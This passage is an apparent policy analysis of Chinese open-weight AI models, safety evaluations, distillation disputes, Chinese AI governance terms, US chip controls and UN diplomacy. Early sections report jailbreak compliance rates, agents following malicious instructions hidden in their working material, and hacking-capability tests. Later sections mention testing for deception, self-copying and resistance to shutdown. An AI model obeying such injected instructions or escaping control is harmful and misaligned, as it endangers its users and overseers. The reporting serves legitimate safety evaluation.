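A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot ban abusers, tighten filters or withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it, because their copies run independently of the developer. If Moonshot found a dangerous ability in Kimi K3 next year, it could publish a safer version, but an attacker could keep using the old one. Safeguards trained into a model can make misuse harder, but CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run a model themselves can get around them, even if the safeguards resist hostile prompts well.

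CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested how well DeepSeek's safeguards resisted jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does not refuse it. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also tested agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow these instructions, which mainly endangers the people using them.

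In 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 still helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

How much damage weak safeguards can do depends on what the model can do. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights were released. They turned off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to compare the models' full abilities. One test measured how far each model could get in exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

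The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

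UK AISI estimated in the same month that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Defenders may therefore have only about half a year before an ability that an American company restricts with filters becomes available to anyone, unfiltered. Organisations that take longer than that to fix known flaws are at the greatest risk.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a sign of how quickly the gap can close. Moonshot says it removed dangerous cyber material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal test, up from 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot reported that the model scored only three points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one key benchmark. Colville concludes that filtering training data slows the growth of hacking skills but does not stop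 it if general coding ability keeps improving. He also reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model and found that it refused none of the questions.

Open-weight models from American companies carry the same kind of risk. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They found that it remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and did not greatly extend what existing open models could do.

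By 2026, the Chinese models were ahead of American open-weight models on cyber tasks. The two institutes called GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model in cyber as of June, and K3 then beat it. Concern about misuse currently falls mainly on Chinese releases because they are the most capable open models. An American open-weight model with the same skills and equally weak safeguards would be just as useful to an attacker.

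At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November, a DeepSeek researcher said that open release could amplify safety problems and that the company was considering restricting some abilities. He added that closed models carry risks too. Moonshot argued that releasing K3.1 Pro gives defenders tools that only a few companies would otherwise have. This argument is reasonable, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for people who want to fix them. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all the important ones, and small organisations often lack the staff to do so.

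Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open releases, according to the Trivium China Podcast. She expects China would then close off access instead of sharing what had happened.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is an ordinary technique. The American complaint is that Chinese companies used false accounts to distil models whose owners had forbidden it. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext (2026).

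| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

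These requests could help train a model in several ways. The simplest is to collect good answers and train another model to reproduce them. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, which would supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Other prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This produces worked solutions even when a company hides its model's actual reasoning.

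Anthropic attributes the first three campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", citing internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The MiniMax switch is weaker evidence, because ordinary customers also switch to better models.

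Outsiders cannot check most of this, since the underlying logs are private. The accusation may be true, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that these controls have failed, when some of that progress came from American models.

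The US government has since made a broader accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described "industrial-scale" campaigns that let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) and said that distillation forms "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

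If the figures are right, the companies broke Anthropic's terms and seem to have valued Claude's answers enough to go to some trouble to get them. The figures don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says that one reseller's network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so separating the two is partly a matter of judgement. Alibaba's alleged total also works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in normal work. The case therefore depends more on what the requests contained and how closely the accounts coordinated than on the total.

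The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their importance, because the later stages of training use little data but matter a great deal. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main round of retraining for R1, so even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could make a difference.

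The claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do is less convincing, because developers outside China have reproduced or adopted several of their published methods, which work without outputs from American models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out data taken from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

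CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and another model, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can only have helped with later versions.

In cyber tests, Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. A distilled model gains least where the model it learns from refuses to answer, and American models refuse much offensive hacking work. But a model would show the same pattern if its developer had invested less in cyber skills.

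The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but did not claim that Beijing had ordered them.

### China's reply on distillation

China's Commerce Ministry replied the day after the agencies' advisory, calling the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral method that American companies also use, and that some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also reports the argument that American AI companies abuse their dominant position through broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements. The ministry said that the US government was using its security agencies to protect private companies' business, and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies.

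The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models; Nvidia, for instance, trained models on DeepSeek-R1's answers. But DeepSeek's licence expressly allows this, so Nvidia did not need false accounts. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself. The dispute is about whether the distiller has permission, which the ministry's comparison does not address.

China also argues that the terms are unfair. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer cannot lawfully obtain the model's answers at any price. In the ministry's view, a few companies are turning a resource that should be open to all into private property. Trivium China Podcast describes this as a new argument that banning distillation is itself an unfair trading practice.

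I would expect most competition lawyers to find this weak. 

A company can usually choose its customers unless it dominates the market, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI compete with one another and with Chinese developers. China also bars foreign chatbots from public use unless they pass its registration process, and the controls it proposed in October would restrict exports of its best models.

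The ministry has a better case when it says the accusations lack a legal basis. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. Copyright is little help either, because American law does not protect machine-written text with no human author. That leaves contract law and laws against fraud, which are hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

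American developers are also in a weak position to demand permission, because they trained their own models on books, articles and artwork without the owners' consent. Many of those owners have sued, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

One of the agencies' recommendations is that providers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

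### What governments have done

The earliest restrictions followed the success of DeepSeek's app in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems soon after. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months while DeepSeek changed how it handled data. In the United States, the Commerce Department, the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia banned it from government devices.

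The Homeland Security order, issued on 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October, goes further. Civilian agencies must stop buying and remove DeepSeek products, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems, which have their own rules, or private companies and individuals.

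The order's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its weights. The concerns about Chinese servers and account details apply only to people who use the hosted service, and the security research the department cites is about DeepSeek's iPhone app. An American company that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre sends no data to China, but the order's wording appears to cover its product too. The order also leaves out Qwen, which has far more downloads and is the model in Cohere's report.

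Members of Congress have proposed a wider ban. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would keep federal agencies from using AI developed in China and other countries that the United States treats as adversaries, with some exceptions. In July 2026 American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation, and China's Commerce Ministry promised to respond.

American businesses that use or sell open models have objected to restrictions. Nearly 200 start-ups asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to the ministry's July statement, reported in Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*. Xinhua reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others urged policymakers in a joint letter not to restrict open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen competition and spread the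 benefits of AI beyond a few owners.

Xinhua presents the letter as a defence of Chinese models, but the passages it cites are about open weights in general. The signatories also have a commercial interest: Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft hosts DeepSeek's models for its cloud customers, and Meta has its own open-weight models. They are still right about competition, since a start-up that loses access to Qwen may have to pay more for a closed model. Their argument does not address misuse, but a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not solve that problem either, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would still have the model files.

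Measures short of a ban could deal with some of the risks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute suggests labelling products built on Chinese models and retraining the models to remove censorship, according to Shopifreaks. Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales, proposes that each country rate models for suitable uses, much as it rates films. Unlike agency-by-agency bans on one company, labels would help hospitals and schools know what they are buying.

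## What security and human control mean in Chinese AI policy

Washington and Beijing both cite security to justify their restrictions on AI, but the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers more than the English one. It includes accidental harm, which English speakers call safety, as well as spying, attack and unrest, which they call security. Chinese speakers usually tell the meanings apart by context, but translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security".

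At WAIC in July 2026, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan*, which here can mean either security or safety, when algorithms take part in decisions. In the official English text, the question begins "How to ensure security", which brings to mind hackers or hostile states. The newsletter Sinocism edited a machine translation of the same speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), where the question reads "how is safety to be guaranteed?" That wording brings to mind a hospital program that recommends the wrong dose.

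The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as both "safety" and "security", sometimes within a single title. For example, the national standard translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) belongs to a series called "Cybersecurity Technology".

The official English also obscures the trade-off between development and *anquan*. Xi said that China gives the two equal weight, a stock phrase that implies they can conflict. In the English version he "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which drops the idea of equal weight. A foreign negotiator who agrees to cooperate on AI *anquan* may expect to discuss model testing, then find that the Chinese side also wants to discuss chip supplies and online content.

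### What "controllable" can mean

Chinese officials want AI to be "safe, trustworthy, and controllable", a phrase from the internet regulator's statement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. "Controllable" (*kekong*) can mean that a system obeys its operators, that the party-state can supervise it, or that China can build and run it without foreign suppliers.

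The most natural reading of Xi's call to keep AI "under human control" is that AI systems should obey their operators, meaning that the operators can direct them, correct them and switch them off.

Political supervision covers what an AI system may say and who may offer it to the public. A chatbot that did everything its users asked would break these rules, because it would answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

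Officials often describe freedom from dependence on foreign suppliers as *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". Xi did so in April 2025, when he called for China to develop its own AI chips and basic software. But *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", can mean the same thing. Banking regulators used it in 2014 in rules that pushed banks to replace foreign equipment, then suspended the rules after foreign companies protested. Xi also used *anquan kekong* in the heading of his security point at WAIC.

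A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A DeepSeek chatbot running on Nvidia chips in Hangzhou may follow its operators' instructions and meet censorship requirements, but it depends on an American supplier. Training a model on Huawei chips removes that dependence, but the operators may still be unable to stop the model from following a hacker's instructions.

"Human control" also has a wider sense. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, mentions an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before Xi spoke. Taken at face value, the essay extends human control to preserving human judgement and power in general. By that standard, an AI system that follows instructions could still be a problem if people stopped thinking for themselves.

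### The security passage of Xi's speech

Xi's call for human control came with a warning to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI.

"Inherent" translates *neisheng*, roughly "arising within", and "secondary" translates *yansheng*, "derived". Chinese standards bodies already used this vocabulary. The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 separated risks inherent in the technology, such as opaque reasoning or poisoned training data, from risks that arise when people use it. Version 2.0, a year later, added a heading for risks derived from use, including effects on jobs.

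Xi also asked for "early warning" and "emergency response", terms from disaster management that China's emergency law uses for floods and epidemics. They suit a government that expects AI incidents and wants to contain them quickly, but they give little indication of whether developers should hold back a dangerous model.

Xi had already warned about loss of control at a closed Politburo session in January, but he was referring to future technologies in general. Observers disagree about why he publicly applied the warning to AI in July.

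Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck that Xi made safety the second of his four points, because Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having caught up. While the models lagged, officials saw catastrophic risk as remote and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu also thinks China wants to reassure audiences abroad, such as the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who in 2025 signed a call for binding limits on AI. Lu leaves open whether the shift is sincere.

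Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China connects the passage with Xi's interest in stability and expects stricter rules, including more testing before release. She has since argued on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. One of her examples is an essay on AI risk by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who also indirectly criticized American laboratories.

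Arcesati finds one hint that Xi is worried about how models themselves behave. He referred to "inherent" risks, which could include design flaws that make a system unpredictable. But the hint is weak if he borrowed the term from the framework, which in 2024 classed AI that seeks power and escapes human control as a risk of use, not an inherent one. Arcesati is also unsure whether officials considering limits on access to Chinese models fear the models' behaviour or the loss of Chinese know-how.

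These explanations predict different policies. A government that mainly fears what models may do on their own would make developers test for deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. One that mainly fears unrest would test what models say, and one that mainly fears leakage would license exports. So far China has binding rules on content and has drafted export licensing rules, but it addresses loss of control mostly in guidance.

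### Guidance and binding rules

China's main guidance on AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published Version 1.0 in 2024 and presented it as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 2.0 came out in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the two versions and finds the later one much more specific about severe dangers.

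It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training. It calls for humans to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also acknowledges that criminals can turn open-weight models into malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks. The only remedy it proposes is stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

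Version 2.0 of the framework also grades risk by how capable a system is, what it is used for and how widely. It leaves the details to each industry's regulators. The framework is voluntary, but guidance can quickly become rules in China. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in 2025.

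Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mainly for Chinese readers. The regulator released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. This makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic statement would be. But they also think that China still gives development more weight than risk, and that control of political content has driven its binding rules.

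China's security assessment and registration requirements apply to AI services for the public in China, so a company using a model only for its own research is exempt. The standard in force since November 2025, which CSET translated, lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination, unfair competition and breaches of privacy, but none is about a model that deceives its operators. An earlier version asked developers to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no test for either. CSET doubts that the government can enforce even the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

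Other measures reach further but ask for little:

- In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. Concordia AI notes that it is in a chapter on what the state will support, so it gives companies no specific testing duties.
- In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
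- The standards committee made agents one of six priorities for 2026, and a basic security standard for them is the likeliest early result.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped shape China's AI rules, as saying that the country's regulation of its most advanced models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Developers do not have to carry out regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

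### Who tests Chinese models

The China AI Safety and Development Association leaves testing to its members. They include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry that runs safety evaluations every year. The association helps foreign institutes find people to talk to, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

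The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in working on the dangers that Xi named. In July 2025, it and the consultancy Concordia AI published a method for managing the risks of advanced models, along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The method sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The tests covered areas such as hacking, biology and self-copying, and none of the models crossed a red line. Companies are free to ignore these thresholds.

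The United States doesn't have a settled system either. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is responsible for model evaluation, and that the classified cyber testing begun under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. But American and British government testers have published results on Chinese models, such as their July assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of the most severe risks lagged behind.

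### What the companies promise and publish

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises much like those of their Western competitors. Concordia AI (2025) reported that 17 had endorsed safety commitments, including red-teaming and openness about risks, drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Thirteen companies signed similar commitments for AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. China Daily points out that the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentions the 17 companies' commitments, though this shows only that the commitments exist.

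DeepSeek joined the first round but was missing from a second round in 2025. Z.ai also signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, under which developers promised to publish the risk levels they would consider intolerable and what they would do if those levels were reached. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

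The broadest outside comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme AI risks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The three companies that failed were DeepSeek, one American firm and one European firm. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape control or threaten humanity.

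These grades measure disclosure better than they measure testing. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-copying and offensive hacking but had not published the results. The safety tests DeepSeek published that month, with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, dealt mainly with harmful answers and jailbreaking. If the source was right, DeepSeek does more testing than its grade suggests, but outsiders cannot check this, and people who download the weights don't learn what the company found.

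Moonshot was more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing figures on the hacking skills that remained after it filtered the training data.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on meetings with people in the Chinese industry, concludes that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Regulators concentrate on information security and political content. These findings match the written rules, and they make concern for stability a better explanation of China's conduct so far than fear of AI escaping human control. They do not show that Xi's warning was empty, since laws take longer to prepare than speeches. Schaefer's prediction of stricter testing before release should be easy to check within a year or two.

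Several people the Asia Society team met said American chip controls leave laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. This is plausible for a small company in the weeks before a launch. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a shortage of chips doesn't stop a company from publishing results it already has.

### The American chip controls

Xi made China's broader complaint about the chip controls in the same passage as his call for human control. "Overstretching" translates *fanhua*, which means generalising something beyond its proper scope. Every state may keep weapons technology from its rivals, but in China's view the United States extends that right to ordinary commerce to hold back a competitor, and forces other countries to take part.

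The US export controls date from October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says they restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets in satellite images, and American officials cannot inspect data centres in China to see how the chips are used. China's armed forces look for commercial technology they can use, so distinguishing civilian from military buyers offers limited protection.

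Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve customers in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

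The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop the renting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a company based in China, or owned by one, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
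- The limit covers one data centre or several that share work, and it applies to chips already installed if their use changes. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer is based in the United States and the parties file monthly reports.
- Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products, is exempt once the parties notify BIS.

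The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If each H100 sustained a thousand trillion operations a second, 750 of them would need about ten months to match the computing used to train the largest Chinese models. A company could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, but training one large model requires chips that can exchange data constantly. The rule therefore allows research and serving customers but makes it hard to train a leading model abroad.

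### The case against the controls

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the US rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to people in another. In May 2025, Washington warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American rules. China's Commerce Ministry made a similar objection, that the United States was depriving other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*.

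Some of the best support for China's complaint comes from American sources. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but BIS issued its rule without waiting for the bill to become law. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

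Washington has also eased the controls when it suited the president. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) allows case-by-case review of such sales. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions may limit the military benefit to China, but the government's share of the revenue does not improve security.

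The exemption for American buyers in Southeast Asia is another weakness. A Singaporean cloud company must wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor does not need. The United States argues that its own companies are easier to monitor and punish, which is true, but the exemption still favours American business.

Washington describes the November rule as closing a loophole, and on that narrower point it has a good case. If a Chinese company may not buy a thousand H100s because of what it could train on them, it makes little sense to let the company rent them in Johor. The rule also seems intended to limit the damage to ordinary trade, since it exempts recommendation systems and still allows access to data centres inside the United States, where American authorities can see the customers. The charge of overstretching applies more to the rule's reach into other countries and the sale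 of exceptions than to the ban on selling China the most powerful chips.

### Rare earths and China's own controls

China also controls exports, and its strongest means of pressure is minerals. Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It has required export licences for seven of the metals since April 2025.

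The security argument for this is reasonable, since the magnets go into weapons. But China announced the licences during a tariff fight with Washington, and in October 2025 it went much further. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export goods made outside China if the goods contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) reports that they also had to file their documents in Chinese. This fits China's own definition of long-arm jurisdiction, since a German manufacturer selling a motor to a French customer could have needed a licence from China's Commerce Ministry.

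China paused the October rules that November, after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, and has extended the pause to 10 January 2027. It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). When China imposed the ban in December 2024, it was widely seen as retaliation for American chip rules. A separate ban on sales to the American military remains and is much easier to defend on security grounds.

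Chinese officials can answer that Washington acted first and that a country under pressure may respond in kind. This is a fair defence of retaliation but not a security justification, because a mineral that endangers China in American hands would still do so after tariffs fall. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology limits while China kept exporting the minerals. Both governments were using what they call security measures to bargain.

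China's draft controls on AI technology include bans on cyberattack tools, which address a clear danger, and licences for top-ranked models, which do not. The November rule on remote access also repealed a Biden administration control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, which was issued in January 2025 and never enforced. China had proposed its own licences for model weights a month earlier.

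## China's record at the United Nations and the AI summits

Chinese diplomats present their complaint about the chip controls as part of a broader principle that all states should take part as equals in developing AI and making the rules for it, mainly through the UN. The fullest early statement of this principle is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice and for governments to decide by consensus.

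The words "social system" give a one-party state the same standing as a democracy. The principle also applies equality to governments rather than people, so people who disagree with their own government have no separate say. In the UN General Assembly, Nauru has one vote for about 12,000 inhabitants and India has one for more than 1.4 billion.

### The case for equal participation

China's main argument is that AI affects people everywhere, so rules written by a few governments have little legitimacy elsewhere. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* quotes Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Secretary-General António Guterres made the same case in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *From solo to symphony*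 (2026), an article in the state magazine China Today, repeats his line with approval. Guterres has an interest in a larger role for the UN, but he does not speak for Beijing.

Poorer countries have been excluded from international AI initiatives. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) notes that earlier initiatives had been confined to clubs such as the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none. China was in between, as a member of the G20 but not of the G7 or the OECD.

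China also argues that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its needs and market principles. Fu said this in September 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The argument is aimed at American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese suppliers, but it is weaker against American bans at home, because the same right would let the United States keep DeepSeek off its own government's computers.

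### Objections

Critics object that equal votes can protect governments from scrutiny, because governments often have reason to shield one another. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. A UN body on AI might be just as reluctant to examine how Chinese police use facial recognition there. Defenders can fairly answer that Western clubs rarely investigate their own members either, though that doesn't make the UN any better at scrutiny.

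Universal bodies are also slow. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024, and the dialogue first met in Geneva 22 months later. By contrast, the governments at the first AI summit commissioned a scientific report in November 2023 and had an interim version by the following May. About 30 countries, including China, each nominated an expert to advise on it. Smaller groups can also agree on stricter terms. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. China has not signed the treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024 and commits its parties to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

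The principle also suits China. It has no vote in the G7 or the OECD, but in the General Assembly it can often rely on the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that makes joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Communist Party sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. Rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. But China's self-interest does not make its argument wrong, and the 118 countries left out of the clubs would have a grievance even if China did not take it up.

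### What the three main texts ask for

China sent its Global AI Governance Initiative to UN Secretary-General António Guterres on 23 October 2023, nine days before the first AI summit opened in Britain (UN General Assembly, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative contains eleven proposals. China asks governments to sort AI systems by risk and test them accordingly, and asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and trace. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, and urges the major powers in particular to be cautious with military AI.

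One proposal would require suppliers to strictly obey the laws of the countries where they offer AI. For example, a Chinese company selling a chatbot in Europe would have to follow European privacy law, and an American company offering one in China would have to censor it.

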